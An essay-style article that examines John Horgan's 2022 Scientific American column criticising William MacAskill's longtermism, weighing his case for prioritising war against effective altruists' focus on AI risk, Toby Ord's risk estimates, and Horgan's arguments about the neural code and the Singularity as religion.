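# John Horgan's critique of effective altruism, longtermism and their focus on AI risk

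## Horgan, effective altruism and the 2022 column

John Horgan is an American science journalist whose best-known book, *The End of Science* (1996), argued that the great age of scientific discovery may be over. In 2022 he published *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, a column in *Scientific American* about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It responded to *What We Owe the Future*, a book by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement. Horgan complained that MacAskill worries too much about artificial intelligence and too little about war and capitalism.

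Horgan has written little else on the subject. Most of what he argued in the column comes from his decades of earlier writing about war and the limits of science.

### A critic of big ideas

Horgan (2026), in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, writes that AI affects him much as nuclear weapons research did in the 1980s: he finds the mathematics gripping and fears that the results will be catastrophic. His first writing job, from 1983 to 1986, was at *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, which according to *About John Horgan* hired him although he had no idea what an ohm was. In December 1985 he visited the Nevada Test Site the day before scientists set off a nuclear device in a tunnel in a mountainside. He hated nuclear weapons and thought the research should stop. But the technical problems fascinated him, such as how to record data in the split second before the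 blast burns up the instruments, and he filled a twelve-page article with them.

Horgan was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 until 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over his book *The End of Science*. The book sold well and came out in thirteen languages. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, coined the word "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science. Since 2005 Horgan has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, where he directs the Center for Science Writings. The institute's *Meet the Roundtable Experts* (2024) credits him with seven books and more than 600 articles. He returned to *Scientific American* to write the blog Cross-Check from 2010 to 2020, then stayed on as a guest columnist. In 2023 he revived the name for a free journal on his own website.

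His other preoccupation is war. In *The End of War* (2012) he argued that people can permanently end war. When Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, asked its contributors for their "last question", Horgan asked, "What will it take to end war once and for all?" He admits that he cannot persuade even his own students that war can and must end. So he is pessimistic about what science can still discover but optimistic about what politics can achieve, and the 2022 column relies on both attitudes. He doubts that researchers will soon build machines with wills of their own but thinks that nations could disarm.

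On his website Horgan says that he has made a living "whacking experts", and that he is hardest on scientists who promote "flimsily supported big ideas". His examples include the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps branching into parallel versions, and the deep-roots theory of war, the claim that lethal group violence is millions of years old and part of evolved human nature. He adds that he lacks expertise in anything. Some of his targets have objected to this approach. In 2016 he told a conference of skeptics, people who debunk pseudoscience as a hobby or career, that he had to bash skepticism because they were skeptics. Steven Novella, one of his hosts, replied in *John Horgan is “Skeptical of Skeptics”* (2016) that this made Horgan "a contrarian, not a skeptic", and that he had attacked a string of straw men. It is fair to ask whether Horgan's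 longtermism column also attacked a straw man of MacAskill's views.

### Effective altruism and how it ranks problems

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2022) begins his long notes on why he is not an effective altruist with the movement's founding definition, which also includes acting on the findings. The first organizations applied this idea to donations and careers. Giving What We Can, which started in Oxford in 2009, helped people identify the most effective charities and pledge a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours followed two years later with career advice. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) explains that the name is roughly the time a person spends at work over a lifetime.

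Effective altruism began with causes other than AI. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic of the movement, writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that it first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. By her account, it grew from a modestly funded Oxford enterprise into a network directing more than $400 million a year.

The movement's turn toward AI came through another Oxford philosopher, Nick Bostrom. According to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), another hostile account, Bostrom introduced the phrase "existential risk" in 2002. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to which the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk both gave large sums. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. If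 future people count morally, and there may be enormously many of them, then the loss from a catastrophe that ends humanity goes far beyond the people who die in it. A small cut in its probability can therefore do more good than a large and certain benefit to people alive now. A longtermist who accepts this will focus on whatever might kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Climate change tends to become a lower priority as a result. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reproduced a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main site for debate, whose author expected climate change to kill many people and perhaps to start wars, but not to cause extinction. AI becomes a higher priority, because a system more capable than people and pursuing its own goals might cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

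To compare problems more generally, effective altruists use three tests: importance, neglectedness and tractability, or how big a problem is, how little worked on, and how solvable with more effort. The tests fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

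The first factor is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable, but one already receives $1 billion a year and the other $10 million. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.1 percent and on the second by 10 percent, so it does a hundred times as much good on the second. A hugely important problem can therefore rank low if it already receives a lot of money. One writer quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called climate change one of the most important problems in the world, but considered engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war more pressing "on the margin because they are so neglected". That list includes nuclear war as well as AI, which complicates any claim that the movement overlooks war. Neglect in this formula depends on how much money and work a problem already receives,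 which need not match how much people talk about it.

Many effective altruists were at first skeptical of making AI a priority. Dylan Matthews (2026) revisited that skepticism in *The AI people have been right a lot*, and the title states his conclusion. MacAskill discussed the movement's future in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He wrote that some observers saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade as a separate AI safety movement grew, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that it work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected questions beyond traditional safety research, such as the welfare and character of AI systems, their powers of persuasion, and the concentration of power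 in human hands, which is close to what Horgan says he fears most.

The movement has no official ranking of causes, but in 2026 AI is plainly at the center of its attention. *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought, is devoted to how to navigate "explosive AI progress". Money may reinforce this focus. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has become one of the movement's fiercest opponents, argued in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic is so closely tied to effective altruism that its stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres wrote this in September, when the listing was still a prospect, so the billions are a prediction. There is also dissent inside the movement. In a forum debate under the post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one commenter warned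 that AI safety work might do harm on balance if it draws resources from nuclear disarmament and better international relations, a view Horgan would presumably share.

### What Horgan wrote in 2022

The column appeared in the late summer or autumn of 2022. MacAskill's book came out that August, and on Scientific American's list of Horgan's articles the column comes directly before one about the winners of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. Only three of his pieces for the magazine are newer, the latest an epitaph for the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024.

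Horgan begins with a stronger definition of longtermism than longtermists need. He says they try to maximize "the number and happiness" of possible future people, but someone can care a great deal about future generations without wanting as many people as possible. This matters little, since he never attacks the idea. He then praises the book at some length. He likes its optimism and its range, from the history of slavery to extraterrestrial life, and he thinks MacAskill excels at conveying how vast the human future could be. He credits MacAskill with raising millions of dollars for causes such as fighting disease in poor regions and, citing a profile in the *New Yorker*, with giving away most of his own income. He says young people in search of a mission should look at the book.

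Horgan spends half a sentence on other people's criticisms, reporting that critics have called longtermism "too white, male and coldblooded". He neither endorses nor answers the charge, but says he admires MacAskill's passion for helping others.

Horgan's own objections begin with capitalism. MacAskill warns against lock-in, his term for values or institutions becoming entrenched for a very long time. Horgan replies that humanity already seems locked into capitalism, and that MacAskill never asks whether a fairer system is possible. He wonders whether MacAskill avoids the question because he raises money from free-market libertarians in the technology industry. MacAskill also fears that innovation is slowing down, but Horgan doubts that innovation is good in itself, especially under capitalism. Horgan thinks MacAskill has fallen for hype about AI, because he sees no sign that machines will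 become self-motivated soon, if ever. He finds it just as implausible that people will one day copy their minds into computers, because nobody has deciphered the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perception, thought and memory. He considers war the greatest threat to both the near and the distant future, and says MacAskill addresses it only as conflict between great powers. He attributes war to militarism, the belief that war is permanent and that nations must therefore keep armies. He calls militarism an "apex problem", one that makes other problems worse, and argues that it passes MacAskill's own tests because it is both neglected and tractable.

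Horgan names only those two tests. He covers the third, importance, by calling war the greatest threat of all, so his argument addresses all three, though he does not set them out as an effective altruist would.

The column's subtitle accuses longtermists of dwelling "too much on artificial intelligence and not enough on war", but Horgan argues that MacAskill neglects war much more fully than he argues that MacAskill overrates AI. He spends the last six paragraphs on war and militarism, four on capitalism and innovation, and only part of one on autonomous AI, where he offers a few sentences of doubt. He does not try to show how much of MacAskill's book is about the danger of an AI takeover, and that danger takes up only a small part of it.

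Horgan accepts more of longtermism than the headline might suggest. He does not deny that future people matter, or that present choices could decide how they live, and his last line, "We owe it to the future", echoes MacAskill's title. He disagrees with MacAskill about which problems should come first. Unlike Horgan, some critics reject the whole enterprise. Crary calls longtermism a toxic ideology, Torres calls effective altruism a dangerous cult, and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* treats MacAskill's book as a vehicle for "billionaire politics". Horgan shares some of that last suspicion, but raises it only briefly, as a question. He ends by admitting that he does not know how hostile nations could disarm safely, and by inviting MacAskill and other "smart, scholarly activists" to help work it out. Novella's complaint about straw men applies in part to the paragraph about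 AI, with its talk of "sci-fi flicks", but much less to the rest of the column.

### How much he has written on the subject

In the column, Horgan criticizes longtermism as MacAskill presents it in one book. The words "effective altruism" do not appear, and his objections apply to the wider movement only so far as it shares MacAskill's priorities.

Horgan did not campaign on the subject either. His website lists columns from January 2023 to March 2026, and none of their titles mentions effective altruism or longtermism, though columns about other things may include passing remarks. He uses the site partly to republish updated versions of his *Scientific American* pieces, including "Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?", which the magazine ran just before the longtermism column. The longtermism column itself does not appear on the site under any recognizable title.

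War and AI, by contrast, come up constantly. Two of the titles, "Dear Feminists, Please Help End War!" (2023) and "Dear Student Protesters, Please Oppose All War" (2024), suggest how to read the 2022 column. In each, Horgan asks a group of people with energy and ideals to take up his cause of ending war. The 2022 column seems to make the same appeal to longtermists.

Horgan has not changed his position in later columns. In July 2026 he dismissed the fear of superintelligent robots as science fiction and said that he worried about "rich, powerful humans" using AI to become richer and more powerful, much as he had in 2022. *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026), from September, describes an AI agent that emailed him to sell him a fact-checking brief for $30. *A Few Ideas About Ideas* (2026) and *The Idea of Order at Hoboken* (2026), from October and November, are personal essays.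 He had also announced a public conversation on October 6 with the writer Robert Wright, whose new book, *The God Test*, is about AI.

MacAskill does not appear to have answered the column, and no discussion of it has turned up on the Effective Altruism Forum. Longtermists have addressed each of Horgan's points in replies to other critics or in their own research. The following sections draw on those arguments, none of which is a reply to Horgan.

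## The case for putting war first

In the second half of his 2022 column for *Scientific American*, Horgan argues that altruists should make militarism their top priority. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. War kills and maims people and drives many others from their homes.
2. Preparing for war costs over $2 trillion a year, money that could go toward poverty, pandemics, climate change and social injustice.
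3. Militarism makes those other problems worse, so weakening it would help with all of them.
4. Militarism is neglected and tractable.
5. So altruists should put it first.

Horgan's conclusion that war should come first doesn't follow from the earlier steps of his argument. Many problems are large, neglected and at least somewhat tractable. To rank war above the others, he would have to compare them, which he doesn't do in the column.

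Horgan had made most of this argument long before he applied it to longtermists. In *War Is Our Most Urgent Problem*, a *Scientific American* post that marked the 2014 paperback of *The End of War*, he called war a "keystone problem" and said that ending it would make other social problems much easier to solve. He repeated the message in his 2016 talk at the skeptics' conference, published as *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*, where he asked his hosts to leave soft targets alone and go after hard ones: multiverse theories, cancer tests, psychiatric drugs and, hardest of all, war. Skeptic's *Bigfoot Versus the Quest for World Peace?* (2016) pointed out that skeptics were used to hearing that they should worry about something more important. Novella answered in *John Horgan is “Skeptical of Skeptics”* that skeptics have a particular expertise and others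 should let them use it. Longtermists cannot give that answer so easily, because they claim to choose their problems by importance.

### What war costs

Horgan's spending figure is now too low. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of global output. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row and has grown by 41 percent in real terms over a decade. The United States spent $954 billion, a third of the total. Its spending fell by 7.5 percent, mainly because it approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, while spending elsewhere rose by 9.2 percent. The recent growth has come mostly from Europe and Asia, although Horgan told the skeptics that the United States was the greatest threat to peace.

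Governments could not simply redirect these trillions. Ukraine spent 40 percent of its output on its military in 2025, and it could hardly have moved that money to health care while Russia was invading. The world would gain the full sum only by solving the problem, and a donor can hope for only a small fraction of it. But even one percent of world military spending is about $29 billion a year, roughly seventy times the $400 million or so that effective altruists direct, according to Alice Crary.

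Horgan conceded in the 2014 post that war had lately killed far fewer people than cancer or car accidents, which makes deaths a weaker argument for urgency. He based his case on how quickly a war between nuclear powers could get worse, and on the moral claim that war is a crime and that the killing of even one child by a drone or a rocket "corrupts us all". That moral claim fits none of the effective altruists' three tests.

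Longtermists are also concerned about how quickly wars can grow. *Great power conflict*, an assessment by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, draws on a dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 people in battle and the average war 334,000. World War II alone, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for about half of the total. Someone who wants to reduce the number of wars will look at the typical case, but MacAskill concentrates on great powers because the few enormous wars matter more to someone worried about humanity's survival.

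MacAskill also gives those wars more weight than a reader of Horgan's column would guess. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a longtermist forecaster quotes an endnote in which MacAskill puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at around 3 percent this century, and writes that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Horgan faulted the book for too much AI and too little war, but the forecaster thought the endnote badly understated the danger from AI, put the chance of a takeover at 35 percent, and saw little of that risk as depending on war.

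### Apex problems and risk factors

Longtermists have their own version of Horgan's "apex problem". Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises existential risk indirectly. He explained it in *#72* (2020), by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about his book *The Precipice*. Ord guessed that a guaranteed century without war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because nations would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total at one in six, so the threat of great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points.

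Horgan's term covers harm of every kind, including poverty and injustice, while Ord's covers only existential risk. Ord also attaches a number to his. Without one, it is hard to know which apex problem comes first, because poverty and corruption also make other problems worse, as does capitalism by Horgan's own account.

Numerical estimates make it possible to compare an indirect risk with a direct one. The second column below gives Ord's 2020 estimates for the coming century. The other columns show how many percentage points of existential risk a fixed sum of money would remove. Those figures are illustrative and assume that the money cuts each risk other than great-power war by 1 percent, and that cutting the chance of great-power war by some percentage cuts its contribution to existential risk by the same percentage.

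| Problem | Ord's estimate | War as tractable as the rest | War ten times harder | War three times easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Great-power war, as a risk factor | 1.7% | 0.017 | 0.0017 | 0.05 |
| Climate change, direct risk only | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If all four problems are equally tractable, preventing war is worth half as much as preventing engineered pandemics and seventeen times as much as removing the direct risk from climate change. War would rank above pandemics if it were three times easier to prevent, and above AI if it were more than six times easier. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Some of the danger from AI and pandemics is also danger from war, since two rival powers might rush an unsafe AI system into use, or one of them might release a virus.

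That overlap is awkward for Horgan. A risk factor matters only as much as the risks it worsens, and AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. If, as Horgan believes, an AI takeover is not a serious prospect, the total drops from about 16.7 percent to 6.7 percent. If war worsens every risk in the same proportion, its contribution drops to about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of the figure for pandemics instead of half. War would move up to second place, but only because AI was no longer in the ranking. Horgan can still argue for ending war on other grounds, but he can't use Ord's estimate of what war contributes while rejecting Ord's view of AI.

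There is good historical evidence that rivalry between great powers makes other dangers worse, and 80,000 Hours presents more of it than Horgan does. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States over Taiwan. These harms all occurred without the great powers fighting each other, which supports Horgan's decision to attack militarism rather than war alone.

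Ord thought effective altruists had a blind spot here. They tended to admire people who worked on asteroids, a tiny risk, and to see people who worked on relations between China and America as outsiders. But he also called the idea of risk factors dangerous, because almost everything society values, including better education, affects existential risk somehow, so people who look for risk factors may drift into popular causes where they add little.

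### How neglected it is

Horgan offers two pieces of evidence that militarism is neglected. MacAskill himself wrote that the risks of war have "largely fallen out of the mainstream conversation" among people trying to improve the world. In what Horgan calls informal surveys, conducted over the years, most people told him they think peace between nations is a pipe dream. Both points concern what people discuss and believe, but the neglectedness test is based on how much money and work go to a problem.

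By headcount, war is not neglected. 80,000 Hours assumes that about 250,000 US government employees and 10,000 people in think tanks and universities work on matters related to great-power war, and that 5 percent of their effort goes to the most relevant issues. That is equivalent to about 13,000 people, and including other countries might double or triple the number. 80,000 Hours compares this with its earlier estimate of about 400 people working on existential risk from AI, which is probably now too low because the field has grown. On these figures, a hundred more people would increase the workforce on war by less than 1 percent and the workforce on AI risk by 25 percent.

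Horgan could fairly object to who is counted here. Many of the 13,000 are diplomats, analysts and defense officials who try to manage rivalry between armed states, and most of them presumably share the assumption he calls militarism. Very few people work on abolishing war altogether. He often recommends one organization that does, the nonprofit World Beyond War. If the problem is how to abolish war, it is certainly neglected, but then he also has to show that abolition is tractable, not just ordinary diplomacy.

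His claim holds up better for nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from around the start of 2024, Ord described a collapse in funding for private work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the money, had pulled out, and experts had to leave the field. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was two years from expiring. Ord concluded that nuclear risk had risen. Effective altruists say they look for opportunities like this, where a field has lost almost half its money just as the danger grows.

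Effective altruists have written about great-power war. One forum series, which began with *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, set out to cover how tension between great powers affects other risks, how likely war is and what anyone can do about it. 80,000 Hours now lists great-power conflict among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. It estimates about a one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050, and a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war directly wrecks the long-term future this century. That wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the risk. But these writings don't show how much money effective altruist donors give to peace work, and the amount could be very small.

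### Whether more effort would help

Horgan thinks war is tractable because people choose it. In 2014 he wrote that a relatively small group of people could end war tomorrow if they decided to, and in 2022 that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky could agree to end the war in Ukraine that day. He is right, and this distinguishes war from earthquakes. But tractability depends on what extra effort from outside can achieve, and a foundation with $10 million has no obvious way to make two presidents agree.

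Horgan adds that virtually everyone except warmongers and arms dealers would welcome the end of war. The economist Chris Blattman, whose work 80,000 Hours summarizes, gives five reasons why wars happen even though they do both sides so much harm. Leaders may gain from a war while others suffer for it. They may want glory or revenge. Each side may be unsure how strong the other is, or may misjudge it. Finally, two sides may be unable to make a deal that each trusts the other to keep, especially if one of them is growing stronger, and this obstacle would remain even if every leader sincerely wanted peace.

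Horgan himself asks how hostile nations can disarm without tempting someone to attack first, how they can limit job losses, how they will settle disputes without violence, and whether they will still need some minimal force against rogue states or violent apocalyptic groups. These questions include the hardest parts of the problem, and it is too early to call demilitarization tractable until someone has at least sketched an answer to the first.

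Until war ends, Horgan wants nations to follow an "end-of-war rule" and respond to violence in ways consistent with the goal of ending war for good. He accepts that violence is sometimes necessary to prevent greater violence. The rule doesn't settle difficult cases. Horgan has argued against giving Ukraine F-16 fighter jets, but someone else who wants to end war might support giving them, believing that a successful invasion would encourage the next one.

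Scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomacy make countries more peaceful. Some think nuclear arsenals have made great wars less likely but small ones more likely. A donor may not know which policies to support. 80,000 Hours guesses, very roughly, that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Since less conflict would reduce about five such risks at once, peace work would be at most about half as effective as work on a specific risk. A person especially suited to peace work could make up the difference.

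Smaller projects look more promising. After slow messages nearly led to disaster during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line between their governments. 80,000 Hours recommends similar work, including better crisis management, tighter control of nuclear weapons, and more people who understand both China and AI. Such work makes a war between armed states less likely, but its success does not show that states can disarm, which is what Horgan wants.

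### Whether war is an invention

Horgan is confident that war can end largely because he thinks it is a cultural innovation, like agriculture or slavery, less than 12,000 years old. He told the skeptics that the evidence for this is "overwhelming". He was attacking the deep-roots theory, whose supporters trace war back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Judging by *Meta-Post*, his list of columns on the subject, he relies on studies of living foragers, prehistoric skeletons and the earliest settlements, which he thinks show too little group killing for the theory to be true. He also relies on doubts about whether chimpanzee raids are an evolved adaptation.

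The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Horgan had named as a promoter of the theory, replied within days in *Steve Pinker demolishes John Horgan’s view of war* (2016), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker doubted that scattered remains from thinly spread bands could be overwhelming evidence for anything. He argued that scholars on Horgan's side had first denied that people without states killed one another in groups, then retreated to denying that the killing counted as war. Whether such killing counts as war depends partly on the definition, since feuds and raids can grow out of a single murder. People with no contact with one another have also fought in groups all over the world. If war is an invention, Pinker wrote, humans are "particularly prone to inventing and reinventing" it. *The State of Tumortown*, another reply to the talk, adds that people had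 reached Australia and the Americas thousands of years before Horgan's starting point, and that both places have evidence of prehistoric warfare.

Pinker's newest evidence was a 10,000-year-old site in Kenya, reported in *Nature* that year, where one group of hunter-gatherers had attacked another. The site falls within Horgan's 12,000 years, so it doesn't refute his date, but it does count against the idea that war could begin only after farming. Horgan correctly replied in his own column that a massacre of that age does not show that war is innate. The evidence the two men exchanged undermines Horgan's word "overwhelming" more than his view that culture matters a great deal. Novella thought that war, like other human behavior, comes from both nature and culture.

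How tractable the problem of war is depends little on whether Horgan or Pinker is right about war's age. Pinker accused Horgan of assuming that if war is ancient, trying to reduce it is futile, and pointed out that people have reduced disease and illiteracy, which are at least as old. Horgan denied holding that view. In an update to his talk, he said that he and Pinker both reject fatalism but that many others don't, from his students to Barack Obama, who said on accepting the Nobel Peace Prize that war "appeared with the first man". So Horgan's main worry is that believing war is ancient discourages people from trying to reduce it. To support this claim about public opinion, he would need evidence that the belief makes people fatalistic, and that less fatalism would change what governments do. His informal surveys show only that fatalism is common.

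A recent origin also doesn't make something easy to abolish. Horgan calls militarism "as deeply entrenched as capitalism", and capitalism is much younger than war by any estimate.

Recent history is a better guide than prehistory. The great powers fought about two wars per century over the past 500 years and have fought none since 1945. According to 80,000 Hours, there would be about a 20 percent chance of a peace that long even if the underlying risk had not changed, so it is encouraging but not decisive. Horgan's favorite example, that war between France and Germany has become inconceivable, shows that bitter enemies can reach a lasting peace. But the two countries did so without disarming. By SIPRI's figures, Germany spent $114 billion on its military in 2025 and France $68 billion. Ending war may therefore not require ending militarism first.

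### Abolishing nuclear weapons

Horgan (2025) returned to the subject on the eightieth anniversary of Hiroshima, in *To Abolish Nukes, We Must Abolish War*. He argues that the world must get rid of nuclear weapons, but that nations will want them as long as they fear attack by other nations, so the world must eliminate the threat of war between nations. He objects that most plans for nuclear abolition, including one that Henry Kissinger backed in 2007, leave conventional forces in place and so preserve nations' main reason for wanting the bomb.

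Horgan rejects the reply that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Deterrence, he writes, did not prevent wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan, Iraq or Ukraine, and it depends on leaders being rational and decent. His point about leaders is strong, given the record of false alarms and near misses. But his list of wars does not rebut defenders of deterrence, who claim that it stops major powers from attacking each other. No two nuclear powers openly fought each other in any of those wars.

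The second step of the argument is plausible, and it explains why countries such as Poland and South Korea have recently shown interest in nuclear weapons of their own. But it concerns eliminating every warhead, and large cuts have already happened while nations went on fearing one another. The world's stockpile has fallen from over 64,000 warheads in 1986 to about 10,000. Cuts on that scale are worthwhile to someone trying to lower the risk of catastrophe, whether or not war ever ends. Horgan's argument also makes his task harder, because if nuclear abolition has to wait for the abolition of war, anyone who doubts that war can end soon has a reason to work on treaties, warning systems and smaller arsenals instead.

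## The case against fearing autonomous machines

Horgan can rank war above AI only if the danger from AI is much smaller than longtermists think. In his 2022 Scientific American column, he argued briefly that it is, because machines show no sign of becoming self-motivated and nobody has cracked the neural code, which he thinks could help researchers build better AI as well as copy minds into computers. He left out an argument he had been making since 2008, that belief in superhuman machines is a kind of religion and distracts clever people from real problems. Each argument has to be judged separately. AI could become dangerous even if the neural code stayed unsolved, and people with religious motives could still be right.

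### The neural code

Horgan made the neural code argument at length in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that he later updated for *Scientific American* as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. He was arguing against the idea of the Singularity, a predicted point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms or ends human life as we know it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularized an optimistic version, in which people improve their brains with chips and later upload their minds into computers and live forever.

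Enthusiasts supported the prediction by estimating the brain's computing speed. A brain has perhaps a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each one handles ten electrical pulses a second, and each pulse counts as one computer operation, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Some supercomputers were already faster than that when Horgan updated his article.

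He replied that nobody knows what the pulses mean. The oldest proposal is a rate code. In the 1930s the neurobiologist Edgar Adrian found that a sensory nerve cell fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger, so the number of pulses might carry the message. In a temporal code, the timing matters too. If 1 stands for a pulse and 0 for a pause, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing in a rate code, because each contains three pulses, but can mean different things in a temporal code. Other proposals involve large groups of cells firing together. The neuroscientist Christof Koch helped revive the opposite idea when he and a colleague found single cells in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of one particular person, such as Bill Clinton. Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal code at all.

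The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain may also process information through genes and hormones, so a count of pulses could understate its power many times over. Rose imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus approach. He argued that the recording would not reveal what he felt, because his reaction depends on his whole history, including a bus nearly running him over when he was a child.

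Rose's example shows how hard it would be to read a mind, but copying one is a different task. Any trace of the childhood bus is presumably in his brain now, and it could be copied without being understood, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they don't know. But the copier would have to decide how much detail to include, and nobody knows whether the pulses are enough. Kurzweil thought the problem manageable because the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. In *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 column for Scientific American, Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome in the ten years since its first draft. He had good reason to doubt that uploading was near.

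The argument is much weaker against AI. Engineers do not need to copy a brain to build a machine that performs the same tasks, and AI has improved greatly since 2022 while the neural code remains unsolved. In July 2026, Horgan himself described how this happened when he praised Anil Ananthaswamy's book *Why Machines Learn*, which follows machine learning from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, the design that led to ChatGPT. Early researchers tried to imitate what they thought brains do, and that rough idea was enough to start from. Solving the neural code might still help AI research, as Horgan wrote in 2022, but the lack of a solution has not held the field back much.

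### The Singularity as a religion

Horgan ended the 2008 article by calling the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* reproduced. He borrowed the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that it was "the rapture for nerds". Horgan found the longing for it understandable, but thought that scientists and engineers should be working on problems such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation, poverty, climate change and AIDS. By 2016, when he summed up the argument for an interview, he had added war and inequality to the list.

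His tone grew harsher. In a 2009 essay called "Science Cult", quoted by Carl Zimmer in Scientific American, Horgan said that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". In the 2010 column he described the Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil two years earlier, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed the prophecy or was using it to sell books, lectures and health supplements. Horgan was still using the word "cult" in October 2025, the date that the list of columns in his *about cross check* gives for "The Singularity Cult".

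Horgan has some scholarly support. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and adds that other approaches to AI are common in Japan.

Horgan wrote the 2010 column in response to a *New York Times* article that, as he read it, treated the Singularity as credible because accomplished people believed in it. He replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made neither resurrection nor reincarnation more likely. That is a good answer to an argument that relies on famous supporters. If wishful thinking explains why clever people believe something, their belief is weak evidence for it. But this only removes one reason to believe in superintelligence and doesn't show that it is impossible.

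The charge of escapism also fits Kurzweil, who promised immortality, better than it fits longtermists. A person who thinks that machines may kill everyone is not obviously seeking comfort, although apocalyptic religions also include destruction. Horgan himself admitted at 62 that part of him wanted very much to believe in the Singularity. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) recalls a drug trip in 1981 during which he became the all-powerful computer at the end of time. He guesses that such a machine would go mad trying to work out why anything exists. Being drawn to these ideas does not make Horgan, or the people he calls a cult, wrong about AI.

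### Yudkowsky's answers

In 2016 Horgan put his criticism to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study how to make advanced AI safe. Their only previous conversation, in 2008, had gone badly because Horgan took him for a follower of Kurzweil. In the 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said that nobody could predict from hardware trends when superhuman AI would arrive, that people were unlikely to reach superhuman intelligence by merging with machines, and that the outcome would not be good by default. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

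Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that some people will be escapists whatever the truth about computer science, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence against the belief. If 30 percent of enthusiasts would be escapists whether superintelligence were coming or impossible, counting them wouldn't help anyone decide which is true. Yudkowsky compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, which a rational person settles by opening the closet and looking, even if only silly people believe in goblins.

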